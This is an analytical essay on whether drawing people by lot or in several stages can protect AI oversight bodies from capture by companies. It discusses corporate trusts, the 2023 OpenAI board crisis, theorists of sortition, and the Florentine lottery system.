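# Random and multistage selection as protection against capture of AI oversight bodies

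## AI oversight bodies and the ways they can be captured

An AI oversight body is a group of people who check how a company builds and releases artificial intelligence (AI). Some are part of the company's legal structure, such as trustees who can replace its directors. Others are outside auditors, government panels of experts, or assemblies of ordinary citizens who study a question for several weekends and then make recommendations. The companies that all of these bodies review have a great deal of money, know their own systems better than anyone else does, and would usually prefer lenient reviewers. Scholars of regulation call a body captured when it should serve the public but comes to serve a company or faction it should check.

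Making part of the selection random is an old defence against capture. Athens filled most of its public offices by lot, and Venice elected its doge, the head of state, through a long series of alternating lots and votes. Governments now use lots to recruit citizens' assemblies, and in one field trial in India a regulator used them to assign auditors to factories. How well the same methods could protect AI oversight bodies depends on how capture happens. Choosing a board by lot can stop a developer from hand-picking its members, but it does not affect what the developer tells them afterwards.

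### What counts as capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Under this definition, a decision that favors the industry is not enough to show capture. Suppose a board approves the release of a new AI model, as the developer wanted. The model may have been safe, the board may have misread the tests, or the developer may have put its friends on the board. Only the last of these is capture, and outsiders can't tell the three apart.

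For that reason Carpenter and Moss set a high standard of proof for claims of capture. The accuser should offer an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry acted deliberately and strongly enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift. They concede that this standard will miss some real cases, but think false alarms are far more common. Their example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission, because the railroads could make use of it. The letter proves only that one interested lawyer expected the railroads to capture the commission, but scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that they did.

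Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the good a regulator does but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would do better to scrap or replace the regulator. They suspect weak capture is fairly common. If they are right, a sensible aim for an AI oversight body is to keep a company's influence too low to decide outcomes, since keeping out every member sympathetic to the company is probably impossible.

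*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists fast technical change, an information gap between companies and regulators, and concentrated resources as conditions that favour capture, and AI has all of them. It is less clear whether capture has already happened. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence the companies had. These interviews are weak evidence about the present, because they record opinions from a time when there was little AI regulation to capture. Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), and describe the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

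### Five routes

A company that wants to control an oversight body has five main ways to go about it.

- It can choose the members, or choose the people who choose them. It then has no need to persuade or pay anybody, since the members already agree with it.
- It can choose who handles a case. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, hears cases in panels, and an audit firm sends particular auditors. A developer may leave the membership alone and steer its own file toward the most sympathetic person on the list.
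- It can reward or threaten members. Gifts and private threats belong here, and so does the "revolving door", through which officials move into jobs at the companies they used to regulate.
- It can control information and the agenda, by withholding facts, by sending more documents than anyone can read, or by settling which questions come up at all. In 2022 Axon, which makes tasers, announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its own ethics board. Nine of the eleven members resigned.
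- It can control the money. A sole funder can shrink a body's staff or let it expire without a word to any member.

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed talked mostly about information. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews and information management in 9. That ranking should not carry over unchanged to the bodies below, because the interviews concerned government policy, and companies appoint many of their own overseers but do not appoint legislators.

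Capture through status, where officials come to share the outlook of people they admire, does not fit neatly into any of the five routes. Experts mentioned it in 7 interviews. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that capture need not be corrupt, since regulators who know less than the companies find it hard not to defer to them. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture excludes deference that nobody engineered, though it may harm the public just as much.

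### Who appoints the overseers, and who pays them

Meta's Oversight Board rules on what may stay up on Facebook and Instagram. It oversees content rather than AI development, but people often propose it as a model for AI companies. One of its founding members does so in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, while acknowledging that Meta chose many of the first members, including the writer. The board now recruits its own members. Its rulings on individual cases bind Meta, but its broader recommendations do not. Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds the board. The writer maintains that this has not compromised the board's independence, which may well be true, but the writer is an insider. Funding still looks like the board's greatest vulnerability to capture, since it depends on one company's willingness to keep paying.

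Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the much larger power to elect and remove directors of an AI developer. Anthropic described the plan in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The company's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search, and they were to serve one-year terms and elect their successors. In a later announcement, Anthropic added that the trustees select new members "in consultation with Anthropic". Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, when Anthropic (2026) repeated that trustees hold no equity and are independent of its management and investors. The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs followed in October, according to Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026).

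The trust's power comes from a special class of stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document US companies file before selling shares to the public, this stock lets the trust elect a majority of the board but gives it no share of profits. The trust must therefore get any money it spends from another source. A separate company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic completed its public offering in November.

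A body with the right to appoint most of a board can lose its majority by leaving a seat empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the seven board seats as they stood in early October, before the offering. The trust had the right to fill four of them, but one had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust still had the right to fill the empty seat, but for some months its delay had much the same effect as losing that right.

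The trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) noted from the filing, so it acts mainly by choosing directors. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported that the company used the exemption to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. Under the terms described in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required share would rise over time.

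Of the five routes, the choice of members seems the most exposed. The company chose the first trustees, and although the trustees now choose new members themselves, the company still has a say in each appointment. A company with worse intentions would start by influencing these choices, though none of this shows that any trustee has favoured the company.

At OpenAI the weak point is below the board. In 2024 the company set up a safety and security committee of its board, and it also has a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evaluations of dangerous capabilities and decides what to send upward. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) examined the arrangement at the time. The chief executive appointed the advisory group after consulting the board, the group's membership rotated every year, and nothing in the published framework protected members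 from removal. The directors relied on this group to learn whether a model was dangerous, so the chief executive, whom they most needed to check, chose the people who informed them. Caputo suggests protecting members from removal, requiring board approval of appointments, and providing funding that does not depend on the company's growth.

The committee does not publish its decisions. Just Security faults it for not stopping OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT, which former employees and others had advised against. The criticism may be fair, but outsiders cannot tell whether the committee objected, agreed for good reasons, or never discussed the features.

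Private auditors and evaluators test a developer's systems or check its safety procedures against a standard. Unless a law provides otherwise, the developer both chooses and pays them, so an auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. Some lawmakers have proposed that the state license these verifiers, which would limit who can do the work but would not necessarily stop a developer from looking for a lenient one among those licensed.

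Red teams, which attack a system on purpose to find its faults, work under similar contracts and also need the developer's permission to access the system. A company can invite the testers it prefers, give them only a week, and show them a version with some functions switched off. Red teams seem about as vulnerable to capture through the choice of testers as through the control of information.

Ministers or agencies appoint government expert panels and pay for them from public funds, so developers control neither the appointments nor the budget. But people who understand the most advanced AI systems have often worked for the companies that build them, or hope to. The main worry is that these companies could sway panel members with rewards, more through the prospect of future jobs than through bribes.

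Unlike the other bodies, citizens' assemblies already select their members by lot, usually from volunteers. The government, company or foundation that commissions an assembly pays for it. Assemblies are vulnerable mainly through their information and agenda, because members start out knowing little about the subject, which gives unusual influence to whoever writes the briefing papers, invites the speakers and frames the question.

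### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI shows what can happen to a board with strong formal powers. The company began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board stayed in charge when it added a for-profit arm in 2019. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid" with it.

Fan and Nguyen (2025) reconstruct the next five days in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. By 18 November investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return. On 20 November Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and backer, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would run a new AI laboratory at Microsoft. The same day nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone, and they asked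 for Bret Taylor and Will Hurd as directors. By 22 November Altman was chief executive again and Taylor chaired a new board that kept only Adam D'Angelo from the old one.

Caputo treats this as the failure of a safeguard. The board used its power to remove the chief executive, believing this served the public, and was replaced within days. The new directors seemed to him less worried about catastrophic harm, and almost half of the company's safety researchers had left by the time he wrote. The employees blamed the old board, telling the directors in their letter that they were not competent to oversee OpenAI and had endangered its mission. Fan and Nguyen cite an unnamed source who attributes the break to a culture clash between directors who wanted to commercialise and directors who held to the nonprofit mission.

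These accounts are compatible. A board can be right to worry, handle the dismissal badly, and lose its seats to people with money at stake. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, deliberate action is easy to show because Microsoft and the staff acted openly. It is harder to show that the outcome was worse for the public, and the board's statement gave outsiders almost nothing to judge that by. It seems safest to call the episode a loss of control and leave open whether it was capture. Either way, the legal right to dismiss a chief executive gave the board little power once the staff could leave together and Microsoft was ready to hire them.

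### What a lot can do

Sortition means choosing the members of a body by lot. Random assignment means deciding by lot which existing members or firms handle which cases or companies. Multistage selection means choosing people in several steps, such as nomination, lot and vote, with a different person or group controlling each step.

A hypothetical oversight board has nine seats, filled from a pool of 120 accredited people, 36 of whom would side with one AI developer. An appointing official who is friendly with the developer could fill all nine seats from those 36. A fair draw would give the developer's supporters an average of 2.7 seats. Some draws would give them more, and their chance of getting enough seats to control a decision depends on the size of the board and the number of votes required.

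Random selection helps protect an oversight body from capture because it ignores an appointer's reasons for preferring a candidate. She may be pliable, owe him a favour, or have once worked for the company being overseen, but none of this improves her chances in the draw. Nobody has to prove that the appointer meant harm, which is useful because capture is hard to prove. The members also have no patron to please, since no one chose them.

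Random selection ignores good reasons for choosing a member as well as bad ones. Suppose 20 of the 120 candidates are far better at judging AI systems than the others. A careful and honest appointer could fill the whole board from those 20, while the draw would seat 1.5 of them on average. Random selection also removes accountability for who is chosen, since the public can blame a minister for appointing a crony, and perhaps vote him out, but can't hold anyone responsible for an unlucky draw.

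The case for choosing members by lot depends on how far anyone can trust the appointer and how much qualified candidates differ in ability. If candidates must pass a demanding test of competence to enter the pool, drawing at random from those who pass sacrifices little ability. If the work needs a rare skill that the test cannot detect, a random draw may sacrifice a good deal, and an honest appointer would be the better choice if one could be found.

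Drawing members by lot protects much better against bribes paid before the draw than against promises of later reward. Each person in the example pool has a 9 in 120 (7.5%) chance of a seat, so a developer who pays people before the draw must pay about thirteen of them for each seat it gets, and any of the thirteen might reveal the bribe. Once the names are known, the developer need only approach the people chosen, and five of the nine would be a majority. It might also promise beforehand to reward any member who proves helpful, which costs nothing until the draw is over.

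| Route | What a lot changes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the members | Removes the appointer's choice, if the draw is honest | Entry to the pool |
| Choosing who handles a case | Stops a company from picking its own reviewer | The list of eligible reviewers |
| Rewards and threats | Makes payment before the draw expensive | Promises, and any pressure once the names are out |
| Information and agenda | Nothing | The whole route |
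| Money | Nothing | The whole route |

The pool needs particular scrutiny because a random draw tends to reproduce any bias in it. If the developer gets another 36 of its friends accredited in place of neutral people, the average number of seats its friends hold rises from 2.7 to 5.4, even though every draw is fair. A fair draw will also reproduce an outlook that nearly everyone in the pool shares.

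Random selection of board members would not have weakened the OpenAI employees' threat or Microsoft's offer, but it might have changed what they could win. The staff asked for the board to resign and for two named people to join it, and one of the two became chair. If the rules had required every vacancy to be filled by random draw from an independent pool, the staff could still have driven out the old board, but they could not have chosen its successors. It is unclear whether a company in that position would have followed such a rule for long.

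Multistage selection is mostly an attempt to keep this protection while still selecting for merit. Professional societies might nominate candidates for their ability, a random draw might then shorten the list, and a vote might choose among those left. A developer that controlled the nominations could not be sure which of its candidates would survive the draw, and one that controlled the final vote could choose only from the names that remained. But more stages also mean more officials to influence and more rules to bend, and a later vote can undo the protection of an earlier draw if enough of the remaining candidates favor the developer.

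## Choosing which decisions to give to people drawn by lot

Choosing people by lot means giving up some ability, which matters more in some jobs than in others. Athens filled most of its offices by lot but elected its generals. AI oversight also includes a range of jobs, such as approving a new model, checking whether a company has kept its promises, and writing safety standards. Political theorists have long argued about which public decisions suit people drawn by lot. They mostly have legislatures in mind, so their conclusions need some adjustment for AI oversight.

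### Guerrero's case for drawn legislatures

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero would replace elected legislatures with citizens drawn by lot, a system he calls lottocracy. He set out the idea in a 2014 article and later in a book, *Lottocracy*. A review in Boston Review describes the book in detail and finds it unconvincing. Guerrero's argument has five steps.

1. Public problems are complicated, and most voters don't have time to understand them.
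2. Voters therefore often can't tell whether their representatives are solving those problems, which leaves the representatives free to serve somebody else.
3. Rich and powerful groups take advantage of that freedom. They pay for campaigns, influence the news, and offer good jobs to politicians who leave office.
4. A lottery has no campaign to pay for, so nobody can buy a candidate's way in, and the people it selects owe their seats to no one.
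5. Those people can then study a problem at length and decide it on its merits.

Guerrero imagines twenty 450-member legislatures, each covering a single policy area such as water. Members would serve for three years and vote after hearing from experts and advocates. He would pay them at least $100,000 a year so that busy people could afford to accept.

The public elects almost no AI overseers, but appointing them makes the case for a lottery stronger, if anything. A company has to influence a great many voters to get a friendly legislature, but to get a friendly safety board it may need to influence only one minister, or may make the appointments itself. Critics mostly doubt that people drawn by lot would stay independent and learn enough to decide well.

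### Whether drawn members are easier to buy

Landa and Pevnick, in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* (2021), argue that a legislature drawn by lot could be easier to capture than an elected one. Elected politicians usually want another term, which limits how many favours they can sell before voters object. A legislator drawn by lot leaves when her term ends, whatever she does. If a trade group becomes known for giving former legislators well-paid jobs, helping that group may be her best way to profit from her position. Nobody has to offer her anything in advance, and a prosecutor could rarely prove a deal.

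Landa and Pevnick consider three safeguards and doubt all of them. Civic duty would require members to turn down large rewards, even though no single member's honesty would sustain the custom. Punishing misconduct, as many historical systems did, would scare away some of the people drawn, and those who still accepted might be unusual in ways that demographic quotas can't correct. A representative sample would share many of the public's interests, but its members would gain new ones on taking office, such as a stake in their own salaries and pensions.

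Members who serve short terms depend on civil servants and lobbyists for information, and officials who dislike a decision can wait for the next group. Members who serve long enough to become independent of the officials also have more time to make deals with industry. Landa and Pevnick conclude that there is no good reason to expect less capture from a lottery than from well-designed elections.

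The lack of re-election matters less for AI oversight, because the public does not vote for a company's trustees or for an expert panel. An appointed member who wants another term must please whoever reappoints her, and at a company this may be the person she is supposed to check. A lottery might therefore remove a harmful incentive from an AI board, although it would remove a useful one from a legislature. The worry about later jobs remains, but it also applies to appointed members. Boston Review notes that any rule Guerrero adopts to keep drawn legislators out of such jobs could also restrain elected ones, so he can't count the rule as an advantage of lotteries.

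The same reviewer points out that powerful groups may have shaped the members' opinions before anyone draws their names. Guerrero believes these groups influence voters through the media, and his lottery would select from those same voters. Landa and Pevnick quote his partial answer, that advertising can make a candidate likeable but gives an ordinary person little guidance on the details of a law. They reply that companies would adapt by promoting broad ideologies, as an energy company might by trying to shape public opinion on climate change. Guerrero also hopes that study will correct members' mistaken opinions, but the reviewer doubts this because companies may influence the experts too.

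The reviewer seems right that a lottery can't correct an opinion most of the public holds, but it does make influence more expensive and easier to see. A company that controls the appointments to a nine-seat board has to find nine sympathetic people. If members are drawn from the whole population, the company must persuade much of that population in public, where its opponents can answer. AI developers may find it easier to persuade the public than companies in most other industries do, because huge numbers of people talk to their products every day.

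### The competence objection

Even honest and open-minded members may not understand the subject. Boston Review accepts that anybody can learn to judge how policies affect people, given enough time and training, but doubts that a three-year term is long enough. The reviewer notes that 54% of Americans read at a sixth-grade level, roughly that of a twelve-year-old, and supposes that two years of teaching might raise such members to an eighth-grade level. They would then have to weigh expert testimony on a highly technical topic, and would leave office soon after they had learned how. The reviewer also asks why we don't let the experts decide if we can identify good ones to teach the members, since nobody asks a random group of people to judge engineers' plans for a bridge.

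The comparison with a bridge is weaker for AI because the experts have ties to the companies under review, and their knowledge is less useful if a company can influence how they use it. Citizens drawn by lot are more independent, but that helps less if they can't follow the evidence.

*Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, the website of Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, describes a more encouraging case of what ordinary people can do. Organisers texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about AI-generated scam advertisements that impersonated Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Thousands of people volunteered, and a lottery chose 447 of them to match the population. The participants met in 44 online rooms and settled on three measures: labelling unsigned advertisements as probable scams, making platforms liable for losses, and slowing down services that refused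 to comply. 85% of the participants agreed, and the legislature passed the law with support from several parties. Tang says impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year.

Tang helped to run this process and so is not an impartial witness to its success. There is no comparison to show how far the advertisements would have fallen without the law, and because an AI system combined the proposals from the 44 rooms, it is hard to know how much of the package was the citizens' own work. The citizens did produce specific measures that legislators could use, but their subject was narrow and the harm was obvious. It is much harder to judge whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

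### Bagg's oversight juries

In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2022), Samuel Bagg takes a position between Guerrero and his critics. He believes lotteries can reduce capture, but only if the people drawn have a narrow task.

Bagg, a political theorist, gives three reasons why citizens chosen by lot resist capture. Nobody can influence who is chosen. They have no careers in politics or regulation, so they are less swayed by the hope of a job or the fear of offending important people. They also don't share the habits and blind spots of the political class, which can include too much faith in experts who turn out to be wrong.

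A lottery among experts would keep only part of this protection. Nobody could choose which of the 120 accredited people in the example pool sat on the board, but many of them might still share the industry's outlook and hope to work for AI companies. If a developer hired a machine-learning researcher soon after she had voted in its favour, people would be much less likely to question it than if she were a nurse.

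Bagg rejects legislatures drawn by lot because law-making is open-ended. Legislators have to choose which problems to deal with, and every choice takes money or attention from something else. He thinks even gifted people would need years of training to form independent opinions about all of it. During those years they would acquire careers, factions and friends in industry, as elected politicians do. Shorter terms would leave them dependent on whoever briefs them. Dividing the work among single-issue chambers, as Guerrero proposes, would let somebody else decide behind the scenes which issues matter most. Members of a drawn chamber that sat beside an elected one would still have to judge whole laws, and would probably take their cues from the parties. Companies that could no longer influence the choice of members would try to influence the people who train them and set their agenda.

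His alternative is the citizen oversight jury, which would review a decision that officials had already made. An outside group could appeal against the decision, or the law could require a review of every decision above a certain size, such as a large merger or defence contract. Jurors would be drawn at random from the population and would have to serve, because volunteers tend to differ from everyone else. For a few days or weeks, they would hear one advocate argue that the officials had favoured a private interest over the public and another defend the decision. They would then vote yes or no on whether there was enough evidence of capture. If they found enough, they could cancel the decision or send it to judges, experts or legislators for further review.

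Lawmakers would fix the question and the standard of proof in advance. A jury on defence contracts might need proof beyond reasonable doubt that a company had manipulated officials. A jury on mergers might need to find only that the merger harmed the public, which avoids the difficulty, described by Carpenter and Moss, of proving intent. Bagg prefers questions about harm because people who disagree about the best policy can often agree that a particular outcome is unacceptable. For example, people can agree that companies shouldn't bribe the official who auctions radio frequencies, even though few know which kind of auction would earn the government the most. Bagg also thinks jurors are safer with two openly partisan advocates than with a single adviser who claims to be neutral.

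Short service makes bribery harder. A developer that won over five members of a nine-seat board would have a majority for the rest of their term. If a new jury of nine made each of twelve decisions over the same period, the developer would need to win over sixty jurors to control them all. Bagg adds that the authorities can police cash bribes and threats more easily than career favours, and that courts already protect jurors through anonymity and monitoring after the trial. But jurors who serve briefly have little reputation to lose by deciding carelessly, while Bagg admits that concern for their reputations sometimes keeps regulators to professional standards.

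To doubts about jurors' competence, Bagg answers that they would need days of preparation rather than years, and that critics have exaggerated how badly trial juries handle expert evidence. He worries more that another body with a veto would make reform harder. An AI oversight jury that could cancel only approvals of new models would make regulation more cautious, but if it could also cancel safety rules, developers would use it against the regulator. In a short summary of the article, Bagg predicts that the threat of review would do more good than the verdicts. That is plausible, but his evidence comes mostly from other kinds of jury and citizen body, and he presents oversight juries as an idea worth testing.

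### Three AI decisions

Approving a model release requires finding out what the model can do, predicting how people will misuse it, deciding how much risk is acceptable, and weighing the disadvantages of waiting. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that citizens' assemblies are badly suited to diagnosing technical incidents, because the work is urgent and specialised and the details may be dangerous to share. Most release decisions would raise the same problems, so it seems better to leave these decisions to qualified people, perhaps drawn from an accredited pool, and let an oversight jury review the approvals. The jury could decide whether the officials had followed their own rules or had, for example, waived a required test because the developer asked them to, without having to judge whether the model was safe.

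A jury is much better suited to judging whether a company kept its safety commitments. Suppose a developer promised to give outside testers three weeks with every major model before release, but gave them five days. The promise is in writing, the events are in the past, and two advocates can argue about whether an exception applied. Bagg designed his juries to review officials rather than companies, but he mentions a proposal for citizen juries to investigate tax avoidance by the very rich. Xiyue also thinks assemblies are well suited to reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately.

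However, the company writes the commitments. A jury would struggle to decide whether a company had kept a promise to take "appropriate" precautions. A company that expects to face a jury may also promise less, or weaken its policy just before a release. Lawmakers would have to set a minimum for what companies must promise. They would also have to give the advocate arguing against the company access to its internal records, because the company would otherwise control most of the evidence.

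Citizens drawn by lot are least suited to writing a safety standard. Writing one means deciding which dangers to cover, which tests can detect them, and what result is bad enough to stop a release. Each choice affects the others, so the citizens would depend heavily on whoever prepared the drafts. But one part of the work, deciding how much risk society should accept, is mainly a question of values, and Xiyue considers assemblies exceptionally good at such questions. Citizens could set the acceptable level of risk and leave the tests to specialists, though the specialists would still have a lot of freedom in turning "no serious risk" into a pass mark.

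*Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (2025) suggests that elected legislators write bills and large random juries choose among them. For AI standards, rival groups of specialists could each submit a complete draft for a jury to choose from. A developer would then have no single author to influence, but the jury could choose a good standard only if one of the groups had submitted one.

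### Ethics boards chosen by lot

After the board crisis at OpenAI, IAI's *We need to democratize AI* argued that the accountability of powerful companies is too important to leave to board members the companies appoint themselves. Conti and Seele (2023), in *The contested role of AI ethics boards in smart societies*, propose choosing the members of AI ethics boards by lottery. These boards are meant to encourage ethical behaviour in an organisation, and the proposal responds to the complaint that companies set them up for show. Their two-step method, "qualified informed lotteries", combines random selection with discussion like that in citizens' assemblies. They expect it to reduce the industry's influence and give the public a larger part in decisions.

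The proposal concerns who sits on a board, so the board's power would still depend on the organisation that created it. That power varies widely among existing boards. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* points out that Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content, while Microsoft's AI ethics committee advises the company's leaders. If managers can ignore or close a board, choosing its members by lot may only make the appearance of oversight more convincing.

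Conti and Seele reject governance by experts alone. As the name of their method suggests, they answer the objection that people drawn by lot lack competence by having members who are qualified and informed. However, a strict qualification would leave a pool of candidates with closer ties to the industry.

### A global assembly as a witness

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI and promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI within hours. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues that such agreement will not stop the race, because each company and government fears that the others will keep going. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist, and Audrey Tang is the same Tang connected with the Taiwanese assembly. They had already proposed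 governing AI through randomly chosen citizens in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), an article written with Andrew Sorota.

They compare the race to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and any one of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after the hare.

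Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who waits in vain gets nothing. If she has one partner, who stays with probability *p*, waiting is worth 4*p* on average, so she should wait only if *p* is above 75%. With three partners who decide independently, she would need to be about 91% sure that each would stay. A little distrust could therefore keep companies racing even if they would all prefer to slow down.

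According to Landemore and Tang, AI labs need a way to verify one another's behaviour and a witness they all believe. Evaluators who are engaged by the labs and use the labs' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival lab, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang want the witness to be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of both labs and governments. Choosing its members by lot suits this purpose because, if the draw is fair, neither Washington nor Beijing can have picked them.

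The plan works only if the companies are in a stag hunt. A company that values winning alone at 5 will race even when it is certain the others have slowed down, and a reliable witness will only confirm that it can get ahead. Landemore and Tang answer that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader, but a company that trusts its own safety work may not believe them.

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a plan from August 2026, proposes a global assembly to approve a "constitution" for AI. AI chatbots would first consult the public about what AI should and should never do, people would then discuss the results online, and the assembly would approve, amend or replace the resulting document. No court could enforce it. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate with some damage to their reputations.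 Governments that refused to take part could also lose access to joint safety research and to favourable arrangements for buying chips. She suggests that the United Nations convene the assembly.

Landemore and Tang answer the competence objection mainly by dividing the work, with citizens judging values and evaluators inspecting the systems. This is reasonable for a constitution but less convincing when the assembly acts as a witness that a company has slowed down, because citizens can't tell whether it has without relying on evaluators. If the companies choose those evaluators, rivals have little more reason to believe the assembly than to believe the companies. The assembly would be more credible if it also chose the evaluators or set the thresholds they use.

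Another weakness of the August plan is that it would begin on the AI companies' own platforms. Landemore chose them for their speed and reach, and she acknowledges that a few labs would control the models that summarise the public's answers. The labs already have some influence in this field. In 2023, Landemore advised an OpenAI programme that paid ten teams to test ways of collecting public opinion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* notes that AI labs fund research on democracy, which they define in terms of deliberation and sortition. A company that ran the consultation could influence what the assembly discussed without interfering in the draw.

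## Deciding who is in the pool

Somebody has to decide who is on the list of candidates before an oversight body can be chosen by lot, and even a fair draw will carry any bias in that list over to the panel. Parker (2011), in *Randomness and Legitimacy in Selecting Democratic Representatives*, argues that a lottery is no more democratic in itself than an election, and that much depends on who is eligible. His examples of undemocratic lotteries include those of the medieval Italian city republics, of which Florence is the best documented.

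### The Florentine bags

From 1328 Florence filled most of its public offices by lot. The most powerful body, the Signoria, ran foreign policy and proposed laws. From 1343 it had nine members, as many as the example board, who served for two months. *Random Selection, Republican Self-Government, and Deliberative Democracy* (Sintomer, 2010) describes four steps in choosing them.

1. Committees in each neighbourhood listed the citizens they thought fit for office.
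2. A city commission of leading citizens voted on each name. A man needed two-thirds of the votes to pass.
3. Officials put the approved names into leather bags and drew from them whenever a term ended. Names they did not draw stayed in the bags for next time.
4. The officials turned away anyone who owed taxes, had recently held a similar post or had a close relative in office, and then drew again.

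The city guarded the bags carefully. According to Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview* of the Florentine records, they stayed locked in the sacristy of the church of Santa Croce, and officials opened the chest in front of the Signoria. The vote in the second step was easier to influence. Belloc, Drago and colleagues (2022) explain in *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* that the commission was made up of the men then holding the three highest offices and 80 others they selected, so the people in power helped decide who could follow them.

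That vote also affected a man's chances of holding office more than the draw did. In 1343 the committees nominated three-quarters of the citizens, and only about 800 passed. About 150 places in the three highest offices came up each year, and the city tried to hold a new vote every five years or so, so there were about 750 places for 800 men between votes. Some served several times and others never, but a man whose name was in the bags had a good chance of serving eventually. The draw mostly determined when he served and with whom. This was still useful in a city full of feuding families, because nobody could plan for a particular group of allies to hold power together.

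In the 1420s expensive wars drove the republic into debt, and the banker Cosimo de' Medici became its largest lender, lending at least three times as much as the next. A government close to the rival Albizzi family banished him in 1433, but a year later the draw favoured his side. Machiavelli, in the translation on the IntraText website, says all nine members of the new Signoria were Cosimo's partisans, though Belloc and colleagues say only that it included people close to the Medici. Rinaldo degli Albizzi urged his allies to take up arms, replace the new Signoria before it took office, burn the bags and hold another vote, but they did not manage it. Cosimo returned, Rinaldo went into exile, and the city made new bags with the Medici in charge.

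The Medici kept the lottery but worked through the *accoppiatori*, the officials responsible for the bags of names, who in many years chose beforehand which names could be drawn. Cosimo, who seldom held office himself, did not invent this method. Accoppiatori had sometimes preselected candidates in the 1340s, and from about 1387 half of the major guilds' places on the Signoria went to men drawn from the *borsellino*, a special small bag of names the ruling group trusted. In the records, officials drawing from the borsellino went through fewer names to fill each seat, presumably because the accoppiatori had little reason to preselect men whom the eligibility rules would disqualify.

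Belloc and colleagues looked for traces of the Medici's control in 34,546 draws between 1393 and 1479. For each family, they tested whether bearing its name changed how often a man was drawn from the bags. With hundreds of families, a few will stand out by chance. Before 1427, four families of known allegiance stood out. Two opponents of the Medici and one ally came up unusually often, and another ally came up unusually rarely. From 1427 to 1456, every family of known allegiance that came up unusually often was on the Medici side. The same was true from 1457 to 1479, and in that period the families of known allegiance that came up unusually rarely were all opponents.

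The test can't show whether the bag was packed with friends' names or the draw itself was rigged, since either would select too many friends. Its middle period also begins seven years before the Medici took control. But the test and the written record together make a strong case. The change also cost the public money, because the republic began to pay the Medici's faction higher interest on its loans than it paid other lenders. That comes close to the proof of harm that Carpenter and Moss ask for.

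Simply counting the new people let in would have missed all this and made the system look as if it was opening up. Power did not become concentrated in fewer families, and 145 families that had held no seats between 1393 and 1426 took about a fifth of the seats over the next thirty years.

### How much the Medici controlled

Historians disagree about what sort of regime the Medici ran. Baker's review of *The Medici* (2016), a collection of 22 essays, traces the argument to two scholars of the 1960s. Nicolai Rubinstein stressed that the republic's institutions survived and the Medici worked through them. Philip Jones thought such institutions existed in form only, in Florence as elsewhere, and equated the Medici with the lords of Milan. Among the essayists, Dale Kent holds that Cosimo had great authority but nothing like absolute control, while Riccardo Fubini denies that the regime was constitutional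 or republican at all. Eight of the 22 essays describe the family's position as ambiguous.

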